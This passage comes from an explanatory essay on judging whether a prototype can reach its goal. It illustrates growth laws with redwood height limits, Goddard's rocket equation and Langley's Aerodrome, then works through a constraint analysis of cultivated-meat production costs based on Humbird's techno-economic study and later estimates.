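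The finding makes sense, since a team that is still inventing a component can't fix the design of the parts around it. But GAO observed programs rather than running an experiment, and programs that begin with immature technology are often more ambitious and might have run over budget anyway. The overruns also don't show that the technologies could not work. Many of these programs delivered late and at a higher price, so the overruns are better evidence about the cost of starting too early than about whether the goal was feasible.

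Engineers have also criticized the scale. It is easier to apply to single components than to combinations, and a system made entirely of mature parts can still fail at the connections between them, so some have proposed a separate scale for integration. Graders have to use judgment, especially about what counts as a relevant environment, and they often want the program to go ahead. The levels don't cover the price of the product or whether a factory could make it in quantity, although those may be the hardest requirements for fusion targets.

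The most serious objection to the nine readiness levels is that they can't be used alone to forecast progress, because the steps between them are not equal. Going from level 3 to level 4 might take one team a summer and another team thirty years, even though both start with the same rating. John Mankins, who wrote NASA's standard account of the levels, later proposed a second scale to rate how hard the remaining research would be. A readiness level records only what somebody has already demonstrated, so estimating the remaining work also requires information about how the difficulty increases on the way to the goal.

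## Working out how difficulty grows between prototype and goal

A method's *growth law* is the rule by which the weight, money or time it requires rises as people scale it up. Two prototypes equally far from their goals can have very different prospects because their growth laws differ. Suppose a prototype reaches ten units on some scale and the goal is twenty. A requirement that rises in proportion will double, one that rises as the cube will increase eightfold, and one that doubles with every added unit will increase 1,024-fold. Some methods also have a *ceiling*, a best result that no amount of improvement can exceed.

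To use a growth law, an evaluator decides which quantity the method has to supply more of, finds how difficulty grows with that quantity, and works out the difficulty at the goal. This tests premise 2 of the fallacy, that the work behind the demonstration can keep making progress towards the goal. The result depends heavily on the quantity chosen, and the distance covered so far is often the wrong choice.

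### Trees and rockets

Dreyfus's man in the tree can be taken literally, because biologists have estimated how tall a tree can grow. The tallest trees are the coast redwoods of northern California. Koch, Sillett and colleagues (2006), in *How Water Climbs to the Top of a 112-Meter-tall Tree*, counted 113 living redwoods over 107 m. The tallest tree now known stands 116 m, according to The Daily Star's *How Tall Can Trees Grow?*

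Two years before that essay, George Koch's team had measured how redwood leaves change with height and extended the trends upward. Water rises through a tree in thin columns under tension, and each extra meter adds weight and friction. Leaves near the top are short of water even when the soil is wet, so they grow and photosynthesize less. The team estimated that, barring damage from wind or lightning, the maximum height is 122 to 130 m, close to that of the tallest trees in historical records.

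Netting (2009) disputed the estimate in *Limitations within “The Limits to Tree Height”*, partly over embolisms, the air bubbles that block a tree's water columns. In *A response to* the same critique, Koch and Sillett maintained that trees repair these blockages slowly and incompletely, so the point at which they form is a sound guide to the limit. The dispute makes no difference to the climber, because an estimate of a limit only has to be accurate enough to show whether the goal lies beyond it. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, and even if the estimate were a thousand times too low, the tree would stop at 130 km.

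Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, launched the first liquid-fueled rocket on March 16, 1926. It burned gasoline and liquid oxygen. According to NASA's *Celebrating 100 Years Since Goddard’s Breakthrough Moment in Modern Rocketry* (2026), it flew for 2.5 seconds, rose 41 feet (12.5 m) and landed in a cabbage patch. It weighed only about ten pounds, but Clark University's *March 16, 1926* reports that it had to burn some of its fuel before it could lift off.

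Height is a poor measure of what a space rocket has to do. A climber at the top of the tallest redwood would be nine times as high as Goddard's rocket flew, and so ahead of it if progress means displacement towards the goal, as Feigenbaum and Feldman defined it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Getting to Orbit and the Rocket Equation* notes that a trip to Mars uses half its fuel on the first couple of hundred miles and the other half on the remaining 36 million. A better measure is the change of speed a rocket has to supply, which engineers write as Δv ("delta-v"). Goddard's rocket averaged 60 miles an hour, or 27 meters per second, and a trip to the Moon takes a Δv several hundred times that. The gap was enormous, but people already knew the law for calculating what it would take to close it.

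### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. If a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at an exhaust velocity v, its own speed rises by a small amount dv. Momentum is conserved, so m × dv = v × dm. Adding up these small gains from the launch mass m₀ to the final mass m₁ gives the rocket equation, which University of Maryland's *Rocket Performance* (2024), a lecture for engineering students, derives in the same way:

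Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

The ratio m₀/m₁ is the *mass ratio*, and e is about 2.718. Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, illustrated the exponential with a rocket that fires a third of its mass downward at 7,000 feet per second, then a third of what is left, and so on. Each shot adds 3,500 feet per second to the remainder. After four shots the rocket is moving at 14,000 feet per second, but only about a fifth of it remains. Each equal increase in speed multiplies the launch mass by the same factor, here 1.5.

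A one-way trip to the surface of the Moon requires a total velocity change of about 15 km/s. *The Rocket Equation*, an online calculator, allows 9.4 km/s for reaching low Earth orbit and a total of 12.5 km/s for getting on course to the Moon, and landing takes most of the rest. The mass ratio then depends only on the exhaust velocity. It is e^15, or about 3.3 million, at 1 km/s, about 520 at 2.4 km/s, and about 30 at 4.4 km/s, the figure Tauber's *Rocket equation* gives for an engine burning hydrogen and oxygen. A rocket of 30 tons for each ton delivered is hard to build, but one of 3.3 million tons is infeasible.

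The final mass in these ratios includes empty tanks and engines as well as payload. Suppose the tanks and engines make up a tenth of a rocket's mass, not counting the payload. Then the mass ratio can't exceed 10 even with no payload, and the rocket's speed can't exceed v × ln 10, which is 10.1 km/s with hydrogen and oxygen. A larger rocket with the same proportions has the same limit, which is below the speed needed to reach the Moon.

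Staging raises a rocket's maximum speed because the rocket drops empty tanks and engines on the way, so the remaining fuel doesn't have to accelerate them. If each stage could reach 10.1 km/s alone, two stages could in principle reach twice that. Niemeyer's *Rocket staging* gives formulas for a rocket with any number of similar stages, and for the limit as that number approaches infinity. The table applies them to the Moon trip, assuming that tanks and engines make up a tenth of each stage's mass.

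| Exhaust velocity | Mass ratio for 15 km/s | Ceiling of one stage | Launch mass per kg landed, three stages | The same, endless stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s | 3.3 million | 2.3 km/s | out of reach | 17 million kg |
| 2.4 km/s | 520 | 5.5 km/s | 49,000 kg | 1,040 kg |
| 4.4 km/s | 30 | 10.1 km/s | 68 kg | 44 kg |

Staging makes the trip possible, but it can't make up for a low exhaust velocity, since even a rocket with infinitely many stages needs more launch mass than the simple mass ratio implies. Staging also helps with nearer goals, such as low orbit. A single hydrogen-oxygen stage built to these proportions could get there with about 2 percent of its launch mass left for payload, and two stages would leave about 7 percent. Semiconductor Engineering gives 4 percent as the share that actual rockets deliver.

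### What Goddard knew in 1919

Goddard had worked most of this out before he flew a liquid-fuel rocket. His 1919 paper was about powder rockets. He measured the exhaust speed of ordinary ones at about 1,000 feet per second, or 0.3 km/s, and found that they turned only 2 percent of the powder's heat into motion. At that exhaust speed, landing one kilogram on the Moon would take a rocket with about a thirtieth of the Moon's mass. He then fired smokeless powder in strong steel chambers with smooth, tapered nozzles and reached an exhaust speed of just under 8,000 feet per second, or 2.4 km/s.

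With this result he calculated the launch mass needed to send one pound away from the Earth for good. He allowed for gravity and air resistance and assumed an effective exhaust velocity of 7,000 feet per second, after a deduction for discarded casings. The answer was 602 pounds from sea level, or 438 pounds from a mountain 15,000 feet high. At half the exhaust velocity, the mountain launch would need 351,000 pounds. In a note he calculated that liquid or solid hydrogen and oxygen might reduce the launch mass to 43.5 pounds.

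Goddard also proposed having a rocket set off flash powder on the dark part of the Moon to prove it had arrived. To find out how much powder this would need, he sealed small samples in glass tubes, pumped out most of the air, and watched the flashes from 2.24 miles away. He could see the flash from 0.0029 grams with the naked eye. The brightness of a flash falls with the square of the distance, so one on the Moon would need about 28 metric tons of powder to look as bright. But a telescope one foot across gathers about 23,000 times as much light as a pupil two millimeters wide, which cut the amount to 2.67 pounds. Goddard wanted a brighter flash, and concluded that a rocket of 8 or 10 tons would be enough.

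He was more confident than his results justified. He wrote that the theory and experiments "together settle all points that could seriously be questioned". The steel chambers in those experiments weighed 120 times as much as the powder in them, but for his calculations on staging he assumed that the metal would weigh between an eighteenth and a fourteenth as much as the propellant. He planned to reduce the proportion of metal by feeding many charges through one chamber, as a machine gun does, and he was so sure this would work that he did not test it for the paper. By the armistice of November 1918, he had an apparatus that flew straight and fired a few cartridges, but the rocket of 1926 used liquid fuel instead.

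So the equation showed how fast the exhaust and how light the rocket would have to be to reach the Moon, and that moderate improvements in either would make a very large difference. It didn't show that anyone could build such a rocket. Goddard had already measured exhaust velocity. The climber has no such figures to improve, because no change to the tree or to his technique would bring the Moon within reach.

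The same equation rules out long flights with the Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s that flew for 21 seconds. In *Not even wrong*, Evans compares it with the Wright brothers' first airplane. He says both were impractical toys, so an evaluator needs a theory of why such a machine will or won't get better. The belt used almost a liter of fuel per second, and Evans calculates that half an hour in the air would take almost two tons, more than anyone could carry.

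His calculation underestimates the fuel needed because it assumes that fuel use rises in proportion to time. The belt also has to hold up the fuel it has not yet burned, so fuel use grows exponentially. To hover, the belt must cancel the 9.8 meters per second of downward speed that gravity would add every second. Over half an hour this requires a Δv of 17.7 km/s, more than the trip to the Moon. If the exhaust velocity is 1 km/s, the mass ratio is about 47 million for half an hour but only 1.23 for 21 seconds. Over 21 seconds the exponential curve is nearly a straight line, so someone watching the demonstration could not tell that fuel use was growing faster than in proportion to time.

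### Langley's Aerodromes

Goddard pointed out that a rocket's cross-section grows as the square of its length and its mass as the cube. A large rocket therefore has less air resistance per pound than a small one of the same shape. The same relationship, called the square-cube law, puts larger airplanes at a disadvantage.

Samuel Langley, an astronomer and the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model from a houseboat on the Potomac in May 1896. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* describes how a spring catapult launched the model, Aerodrome No. 5, which flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds and landed gently on the river. This was the first successful flight by an unpiloted, engine-driven, heavier-than-air craft of substantial size. A second flight that day covered 2,300 feet, and another in November covered nearly 4,700. According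 to Linda Hall Library's *Langley’s Aerodrome*, these successes led Langley to believe that, given the resources, he could soon build a machine that carried a pilot.

The full-size Aerodrome was about four times as long as the model. If a builder multiplies every length by four and keeps the same materials, the wing area rises 16 times and the weight 64 times. Each square foot of wing then has to carry four times the weight. Lift rises as the square of the speed, so the machine has to fly twice as fast to stay up. Other requirements follow:

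- The engine has to deliver about 128 times the power, because it moves 64 times the weight at twice the speed.
- The stress in the wing spars rises fourfold, because the load goes up 64 times and the cross-section of the wood only 16 times.
- The catapult has to supply 256 times the energy, because energy rises with weight and with the square of the speed.

These show that a good model becomes a worse airplane when enlarged exactly, and that the builder has to compensate elsewhere in the design, but none of them makes a full-size airplane impossible. The 1896 model weighed 25 pounds, according to On Verticality's *Samuel Langley’s Aerodrome*, so an exact enlargement would have weighed 1,600. Linda Hall Library puts the full-size machine at 750 pounds with its pilot, and its engine at 52 horsepower. Because it weighed less than half as much as an exact enlargement, it needed to fly only about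 1.4 times as fast as the model, but the lighter frame still had to be strong enough.

The machine failed twice. On October 7, 1903, its pilot, Charles Manly, felt a great shock at the end of the launching rails and went straight into the river. *Manned Flight Attempts* quotes a reporter who wrote that the machine slid into the water "like a handful of mortar". On December 8 the machine's rear wings folded up as it left the catapult.

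Langley blamed the launching gear both times, saying it had caught on the machine. Manly agreed, and an army observer reported in October that a post bracing the front wings had caught on the launching car. Launching had worried Langley for years. *The “Air-Runners”* recounts that his team had tried dropping early models from 25 feet before it settled on the catapult. But *Rebuilding a Reputation* points out that the photographs show wings deforming or collapsing in both launches, which suggests another cause.

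Later engineers have mostly blamed the structure. A 1955 textbook on the bending of aircraft in flight suggested that the air had twisted the wings until they failed. NASA engineers tested the restored wings in 1981 and found that they lacked stiffness, especially against twisting. In 2004, Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the structure could not bear the loads at launch. Both explanations may be right, since a snagged post would have pulled on wings that were already too weak.

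The Smithsonian had the Aerodrome rebuilt in 1914. Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* says that Charles Walcott, by then the Smithsonian's secretary, wanted to test Langley's claim about the catapult, and that a success might also help break the Wrights' patent. Glenn Curtiss, whom the Wrights were suing, did the work and strengthened the frame. With the original engine, by then down to about 35 horsepower, the machine only hopped up to 150 feet across a lake, but it flew for miles after Curtiss's crew fitted an 80-horsepower engine. In 1915, when they put back a rear support like the original, the rear wings folded again. These trials support the view that the original structure was too weak, but they don't show whether the 52 horsepower of 1903 would have been enough.

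The square-cube law explains why a bigger frame is harder to make strong, and why nobody could assume from the model's success that a full-size machine would also succeed. It does not explain either crash. Nine days after the second one, the Wright brothers flew a piloted machine of about the same weight, so an airplane of that size was possible despite the law.

### Extending a trend

People who don't know the growth law often plot past results against time and extend the line to see when it will reach the goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon argued this way when they said that their chess and logic programs needed only moderate extrapolation. The argument assumes that whatever produced the past improvement will keep working at the same rate, and that reaching the goal takes only more of the same improvement. A growth law gives a reason to accept or reject the first assumption, which a record of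 past results does not.

Langley's flights show how the second assumption can fail. His longest distance rose from 3,300 to nearly 4,700 feet in six months. He set those records with 25-pound models, but his goal was a machine thirty times as heavy with a man in it. Extending a straight line through the two results gives a flight of more than four miles by the end of 1903, but it can't predict how the larger machine would perform, because building that machine was a different problem.

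Even when the goal only requires more of the same improvement, past data may not show when that improvement will slow. Many technologies improve along an S-shaped curve, which rises by a steady percentage at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The standard curve of this kind, the logistic, starts out very close to an exponential fitted to its early years. When the logistic is at 1 percent of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 1 percent above it. At 10 percent of the ceiling the gap is 11 percent, which scatter in the data could easily hide. At 50 percent, the exponential is twice as high. By the time researchers can tell the two curves apart, much of the improvement has already happened.

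A trend is better evidence when the record is long, the extrapolation is short, and the cause is known. Koch's tree limit is an extrapolation, but it reaches only 9 to 17 m beyond the tallest tree his team had studied, and it is based on a known cause, the difficulty of lifting water. Goddard extrapolated much further, from chambers on a test stand to the Moon. He could do so because the rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, which holds at any speed a rocket will reach. Simon and his colleagues extrapolated a long way without a known cause to rely on.

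### Unknown laws and new methods

For many projects, nobody knows the growth law at the start. The Georgetown translation program of 1954, for instance, gave only one point on the curve. Researchers can estimate the law by running the method at several sizes and recording how much work each one takes. If doubling the size quadruples the work, and the next doubling does the same, the work probably grows as the square of the size. If the second doubling multiplies the work by six or eight, the growth is steeper than a square, and an extrapolation from the first two sizes would underestimate the work at larger ones. In some cases the structure of the task reveals the law, as in chess, where the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move a program looks ahead.

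This kind of measurement can miss a requirement that appears only at a larger size. It can also mislead if the builders add people or money at each step without counting them.

A growth law also applies to a particular method, and a new method can have a different one. Evans gives the example of the inventor Hiram Maxim, who wrote that by the late 19th century he had solved everything about flight except the engine. He could not build a steam engine with enough power for its weight, and then other people developed the internal combustion engine. An evaluator might have correctly worked out that steam engines were too heavy for a piloted airplane, but wrongly concluded that piloted flight was impossible. Before the new engine existed, though, Maxim had no grounds for predicting when flight would succeed, and Evans says that hoping something unknown will turn up is not a plan.

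When a calculation shows that a method cannot reach the goal, the conclusion should be limited to that method, because another may still work. A demonstration can also help people who use a different method. The Wright brothers built a different airplane from Langley's, but the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says that Langley's models proved to them that "the thing could be done" when they were deciding whether to take up the problem.

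## Finding the constraints that could stop a process

A growth law describes a single requirement, such as the fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. A factory has many requirements, and failing to meet any one of them can stop it. A *constraint* is a requirement that may be impossible or too costly to meet at the scale of the goal. An evaluator can look for constraints in this order:

1. Draw the whole process, from raw inputs to the product a customer receives.
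2. Write a balance for everything the process uses up, gives off or has to control: mass, energy, heat, time, errors and money.
3. Compute each balance at the scale of the goal.
4. Compare the results with physical law, the properties of materials, world supply, and a price that buyers would accept.
5. Rank the shortfalls by the factor of improvement they need, and find out whether any related industry has achieved that factor.
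6. Sort the constraints into hard and soft, and check whether easing one makes another worse.

A hard constraint follows from a law of nature or a proof. A soft one reflects present methods, prices or supplies, and can move.

Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in tanks, is a good example because its first demonstration was real and famous, and analysts have since published estimates of what full-scale production would cost.

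### The burger and the goal

In 2013, Mark Post of Maastricht University presented a hamburger grown from cattle cells. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* reports that it took two years to develop and cost €250,000 (about $325,000 at the time). *Scale-Up Economics for Cultured Meat* (Humbird, 2020) says this was the total of the project's direct costs before the event, including months of wages for scientists and technicians.

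In 2015 Post forecast that large-scale production would cost $65 per kilogram, but published no workings. Some observers turned this into $11 a burger, though nobody had made a burger for that amount. Humbird, a process consultant, later met entrepreneurs and investors who believed that the cost had fallen by five orders of magnitude in two years. They were comparing the bill for a research project with Post's forecast.

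The grant maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Humbird's report, which is a techno-economic analysis. For this kind of study, an analyst designs a full-scale plant on paper, calculates its inputs and outputs, prices the equipment and supplies, and works out a cost per unit of product. Humbird thinks a responsible analysis can be wrong by a factor of two but not ten, as long as its assumptions hold. *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (Humbird, 2021), a journal article, summarizes the results.

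He set the goal at 100,000 metric tons of cells a year, enough for ten million people to eat 10 kilograms each. That is about 0.03 percent of the world's meat. He put the acceptable cost at about $25 per kilogram when the cells leave the growth tanks, which he expected to mean a supermarket price of at least $50. This threshold is generous because it lets mince cost as much as a premium cut. *Feeding the Future*, a review from July 2026, says the cost must be below $5 to match conventional meat.

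### Growing the cells

The process starts with a small sample of cells from an animal. Technicians develop a cell line from it and store it frozen. To make a batch, they thaw some of the cells and grow them in a series of larger and larger tanks, called bioreactors. Each tank must supply the cells with water, oxygen, sugar, amino acids (the building blocks of protein) and growth factors (proteins that regulate the cells' growth), and remove carbon dioxide, heat and other wastes. At the end, a centrifuge removes most of the liquid, and the cells go to a food plant that shapes them into something like mince or nuggets. A product with the structure of a steak needs further steps, but it also depends on growing cells in bulk, so Humbird costed only the bulk growth.

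Humbird's model cells double once a day. Growing from a single cell to the 1.8 tons that his main production tank would hold at harvest takes 49 doublings, or seven weeks. Ordinary muscle and fat cells stop dividing after about 50 generations. A plant that relied on them would need frequent new samples, which might each behave differently, so Humbird assumed the plant would need a line of cells that can divide indefinitely.

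Fast-growing animal cells burn their food inefficiently and release lactate and ammonia, which poison them before they fill the tank. When Humbird simulated a 20,000-liter tank of these cells, ammonia reached a harmful level at a density of 7 grams of cells per liter, which gives a batch of only about 110 kilograms. He therefore based his model plant on cells with a much more efficient metabolism, which reached 110 grams per liter. Drug companies have methods for improving cells in this way, such as selecting lines that reabsorb lactate. But Humbird's cost estimates already include this sixteenfold improvement in density, so they don't apply to ordinary cells.

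Humbird also calculated how much slow growth, small tanks and limited oxygen would raise the cost by themselves. He modeled a baker's yeast factory and got a production cost of $1.89 per dry kilogram, a little below the wholesale prices of $2.20 to $2.80. He then gave the yeast the growth rate, tank size and oxygen supply he expected for animal cells. A factory costing about the same to build now made a tenth as much yeast, and the cost rose to $12.90. These limits multiply the cost by almost seven, not counting the amino acids that animal cells need and yeast doesn't.

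### Oxygen, carbon dioxide and heat

Operators supply oxygen by blowing bubbles through the tank. Animal cells have no rigid wall, and bubbles bursting at the surface can kill them, so the gas has to flow gently. With ordinary air, a 20,000-liter tank can supply enough oxygen for only about 50 grams of cells per liter. Humbird's solution was to use gas that is 90 percent oxygen, which the plant would make on site for less than 20 cents per kilogram of cells.

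Supplying more oxygen can cause carbon dioxide to build up. Cells release roughly one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen they take in, and the bubbles that bring the oxygen also carry the carbon dioxide away. With air, the cells run short of oxygen before carbon dioxide becomes a problem. Enriched gas supports more than twice as many cells at the same flow, so carbon dioxide builds up until it slows their growth. Operators could remove it by increasing the flow, but the extra bubbles would kill more cells. Oxygen supply and the cells' tolerance of bubbles are both soft constraints, but chemistry ties the carbon dioxide cells release to the oxygen they use, and a more efficient metabolism won't change that.

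The conflict is worse in larger tanks because the cells fill the tank's volume, while the gas rises through its cross-section, which grows more slowly than the volume (the square-cube law). Humbird estimated that a 200,000-liter tank could hold only about 70 grams of cells per liter. But larger tanks cost less per liter of capacity. A 200,000-liter tank costs $6.8 million installed, compared with $1.5 million for a 20,000-liter tank. When his model included both effects, the cheapest size was 50,000 liters.

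Humbird expected no serious cooling problem in tanks of up to 200,000 liters. Each animal cell gives off about 60 trillionths of a watt, so a full 20,000-liter tank produces about 35 kilowatts. Fast-growing microbes can produce enough heat to limit the size of the tank. Somebody who took a list of constraints from microbial fermentation, without doing the calculations for animal cells, would have worried about heat and might have missed carbon dioxide.

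### Sterility and the accumulation of errors

Cultivated-meat companies often compare their future plants to breweries. Beer is acidic, and brewers add enough yeast to crowd out a few stray microbes. But an animal cell culture is warm and pH-neutral, which suits bacteria, and a contaminated batch is normally lost. Bacteria can double every 20 minutes. At that rate, a single bacterium's descendants would outweigh the animal cells in a full tank in about 21 hours if food and oxygen held out.

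Many separate operations have to go right for a batch to stay clean, such as transfers between tanks, filter changes and additions of nutrients. If a process has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the failures are independent, and any failure ruins the result, then the whole process succeeds with probability

pⁿ

If a process needs 100 independent steps to succeed and each has a 99 percent chance, the whole process succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and at 99.99 percent, 99 percent of the time. These figures are illustrations, not measured contamination rates. When failures are rare, the result depends almost entirely on the average number of failures per run, n × (1 − p), where n is the number of steps and p is each step's chance of success. A process with ten times as many steps therefore needs a failure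 rate per step ten times lower to do equally well. So a demonstration with a few steps can work nearly every time while a longer process built from the same steps usually fails.

Checking and repair can remove the problem. Suppose the team checks each of the 100 steps, the check catches 99 percent of failures, and the team repeats any step found to have failed. An undetected failure then happens about once in 10,000 steps, so the process succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the team repeats only about one step in a hundred. If the check catches only half of the failures, success drops to about 60 percent. This only works if the team finds each failure before it does lasting damage and can undo it or go back to a good copy. The check must also not share the fault it is meant to detect. A faulty batch of test kits could miss the same contaminant at every stage.

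Cell culture meets these conditions only partly. Technicians can test a small tank before using it to start a larger one, and can go back to the frozen stock if the test fails. They can't remove bacteria from 1.8 tons of living cells. Viruses are even harder to remove, because drug companies do it after filtering out the cells, and in a meat plant the cells are the product. But a plant with 24 production tanks usually loses one batch rather than all 24. The formula can also overestimate losses when failures cluster. If one faulty valve causes ten failures in the same batch, they ruin only that batch.

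Humbird assumed that plants would avoid contamination by using clean rooms, steam-sterilized pipes, filters and extensive automation. He therefore counted the cost of these measures instead of estimating a contamination rate.

### Amino acids and growth factors

The mass balance for protein is a hard constraint because cells can't contain more protein than the amino acids they receive can make. A kilogram of Humbird's cells is 70 percent water and contains about 210 grams of protein. His figures for the amino acids needed to grow that kilogram add up to about 260 grams. Some of the difference leaves as water when amino acids link together, and the cells also burn some of the amino acids or use them to make DNA and RNA.

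To make 100,000 tons of meat a year, the industry would need more of each of ten amino acids, out of the 19 on his list, than the world produces. For example, it would need 1,100 tons of asparagine a year, when the world made about 100. Producers already make over two million tons of lysine, but mostly for animal feed, and feed-grade lysine can contain traces of metals that would probably end up in the meat.

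To estimate future prices, Humbird plotted the prices of amino acids against the quantities sold. Those sold in ten times the quantity were about 73 percent cheaper. By this rule, the amino acids would still add about $19 to the cost of each kilogram of cells. A cheaper alternative is a hydrolysate, a mixture of amino acids made by breaking down the protein in a crop such as soybeans. Humbird estimated that a hydrolysate costing $2 per kilogram would save almost $16 per kilogram of cells. But no hydrolysate at the time could fully replace the purified amino acids, and he called the idea somewhat speculative. Researchers are still looking for alternatives, and *Microbial Hydrolysates as Amino Acid Source in Cell Culture Media* (2026) discusses mixtures made from microbes.

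Growth factors show how the largest cost can change with scale. In the laboratory, growth factors and other purified proteins make up most of the cost of the nutrient liquid, or medium, according to *Exploring cost reduction strategies for serum free media development*. Humbird expected one growth factor, TGF-β, to cost $9 million to $24 million per kilogram even at his scale. But producing 100,000 tons of meat a year would take only one to four kilograms of it, adding less than 40 cents to the cost of each kilogram of meat. He estimated that all the growth factors together would add $3 to $4 per kilogram. This assumes that the cells don't consume them or break them down, though he admitted they almost certainly would.

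### The cost per kilogram

Humbird estimated the costs of two plants, each producing almost 7,000 tons a year. The first grows cells in batches in 24 tanks of 20,000 liters each. The second uses perfusion, in which the liquid circulates through a filter that keeps the cells in and lets the wastes out. This allows 195 grams of cells per liter, but the largest filters he could find limited each tank to 2,000 liters, so the plant needs 96 tanks.

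| Cost per kilogram of cells | Batches | Perfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Amino acids and glucose | $19 | $18 |
| Growth factors | $3 | $3 |
| Filters, utilities and labor | $3 | $8 |
| Building and maintaining the plant | $12 | $23 |
| Total (the perfusion figures differ by rounding) | $37 | $51 |

Amino acids account for half the cost of the batch design, and the plant accounts for another third. The plant costs $328 million to build, and Humbird counted 24 percent of that as an annual cost for repayment, maintenance and insurance. Perfusion makes better use of each liter but uses smaller tanks, which cost more per liter. A 2,000-liter tank costs $856,000 to install, more than half the price of one ten times its size.

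The table also shows which improvements could bring the cost down to the $25 target. Cheap hydrolysate lowers the cost of the batch design to $22, but the perfusion design stays above the target. If the plant cost nothing, the batch design would only just reach $25. Humbird concluded that a better metabolism and cheap nutrients were both necessary for affordable meat, but not sufficient.

The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, disputed Humbird's estimate of the plant's cost. Engineers often estimate total investment as a multiple of the price of the bare equipment. The institute's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* puts Humbird's multiple at 6.6 and argues that 3 to 5 is more likely. If all the plant costs fell in proportion, the batch design's product would cost $30 to $34 per kilogram. The objection matters but doesn't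 settle the question by itself, and cheaper amino acids would make a larger difference.

### Ranking and sorting the shortfalls

The next table ranks four shortfalls in the batch design. For amino acids, it gives how far the price would have to fall to bring the total cost to $25 with no other savings.

| Shortfall | From | To | Factor | Has a related industry done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of cells in a batch | 7 g per liter | 110 g per liter | 16 | Partly: drug companies commonly reach up to about 45 |
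| World supply of asparagine | 100 tons | 1,100 tons | 11 | Yes, for lysine, at lower purity |
| Cost of amino acids per kg of cells | $19 | $7 | 2.7 | Not at the purity cell culture needs |
| World volume of sterile cell-culture tanks | The whole drug industry's | That plus 10 million liters | More than 2 | Yeast and fuel makers have more, in less sterile tanks |

The largest factor is not always the most serious. A chemical company could probably make eleven times as much asparagine if somebody ordered it, but nobody knew how to make amino acids both cheap enough and pure enough. The evaluator needs the last column as well as the factor to see this. Humbird also worked out the total cost of growing cells in a typical antibody factory. It was about $2,200 per kilogram, 88 times his target, but he called the comparison "odious" because such a factory is designed to make the antibody and treats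 the cells as waste.

None of the hard constraints rules out cultivated meat. The cells need protein, but Humbird estimates that the annual US soybean crop contains enough for about 100 million tons of cells, almost a third of the world's meat. The obstacles he found are soft, and his conclusion is about cost. But he argued that people shouldn't expect costs to fall as they did for computer chips. Chip makers could shrink a transistor a thousandfold in length, while living cells and chemical equipment already run at 30 to 80 percent of their theoretical efficiency, so they have far less room to improve.

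Soft constraints can still block a project if they conflict. Soybean hydrolysate makes the nutrients cheaper, but an ingredient that comes almost straight from a farm is more likely to carry viruses. Heat sterilizes ingredients cheaply, but it can damage amino acids, and they react with sugar if it is in the same liquid. Filtering avoids the damage but costs more. Humbird also suspected that cells can't be both very efficient and very fast-growing, although he assumed both in his model. A forecast that adds up the savings from cheap ingredients, simple sterilization and efficient cells may therefore describe a plant that nobody can build.

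### Analyses that reach lower costs

Published estimates for cultivated meat range from $2 to $400,000 per kilogram, according to *Nutrient recovery in cultured meat systems*. Most of this spread comes from differing assumptions, such as those about cell density, growth rate, tank size and future ingredient prices, so two estimates can differ a thousandfold even when they are based on the same laboratory measurements.

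CE Delft's *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021) starts from current technology and prices, then explores ways to cut the cost in full-scale plants by 2030. *Entomoculture*, a study of meat from insect cells, reports that the cost in these scenarios falls from $149 to $5.66 per kilogram. The analysts changed the density and size of the cells, the length of the production run and the price of the growth factors, and the low figure is best read as the cost if all of these changes are achieved. *Entomoculture* calls the changes rather optimistic, and notes that CE Delft used confidential company data, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

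The strongest challenge to Humbird's numbers is an experiment by Pasitka, Wissotsky and colleagues (2024), reported in *Empirical economic analysis shows cost-effective continuous manufacturing of cultivated chicken*. They grew chicken cells by perfusion for over 20 days with repeated harvests, and reached 130 million cells per milliliter in an animal-free medium that cost $0.63 per liter. From these results, they calculated that a theoretical 50,000-liter plant could produce chicken for $6.20 per pound, or $13.70 per kilogram.

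| | Humbird's perfusion plant | Pasitka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | A model mammalian cell with an improved metabolism | Chicken cells grown in the laboratory |
| Wet cells per liter | 195 g | 430 g |
| Largest tank with a filter | 2,000 liters | 5,000 to 25,000 liters, by the laboratory's account |
| Yearly output per 1,000 liters | 36 tons | 43 tons |
| Cost per kilogram | $51 | $13.70 |

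The figure for tank size comes from the website of the laboratory at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The output is calculated from the university's *Breakthrough in Cost-Effective Production of Cultivated Meat*, which projects 2.14 million kilograms a year. The two plants would get similar amounts of meat from each liter of tank, so yield can't explain a nearly fourfold difference in cost. The difference must come from cheaper nutrients and a cheaper plant. Humbird's amino acids alone cost $18 per kilogram of cells, more than the entire $13.70.

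The mass balance can be used to test the lower figure. At $0.63 a liter, $13.70 buys about 22 liters of medium, with nothing left for the plant, labor or electricity. If chicken cells need about as much protein as Humbird's, those 22 liters have to contain 260 grams of amino acids, or 12 grams per liter. If half the money goes to those expenses, the medium has to contain 24 grams per liter at the same price. The claim therefore depends on whether a medium that rich can still cost $0.63 a liter. The experiment is good evidence that chicken cells can grow very densely for weeks in a cheap medium, but the cost of meat from a 50,000-liter plant is still a projection.

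Green Queen's *Cultivated Chicken for $6 Per Pound?* compares a production cost of $6.20 per pound with the retail price of organic chicken and says the two are in line. If that cost doubled by the time the chicken reached shops, as Humbird expected for his own product, customers would pay over $12 per pound. Green Queen also cites an investor who said that manufacturers would need to reach $2.92 per pound to compete with conventional meat.

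### Plants and closures up to late 2026

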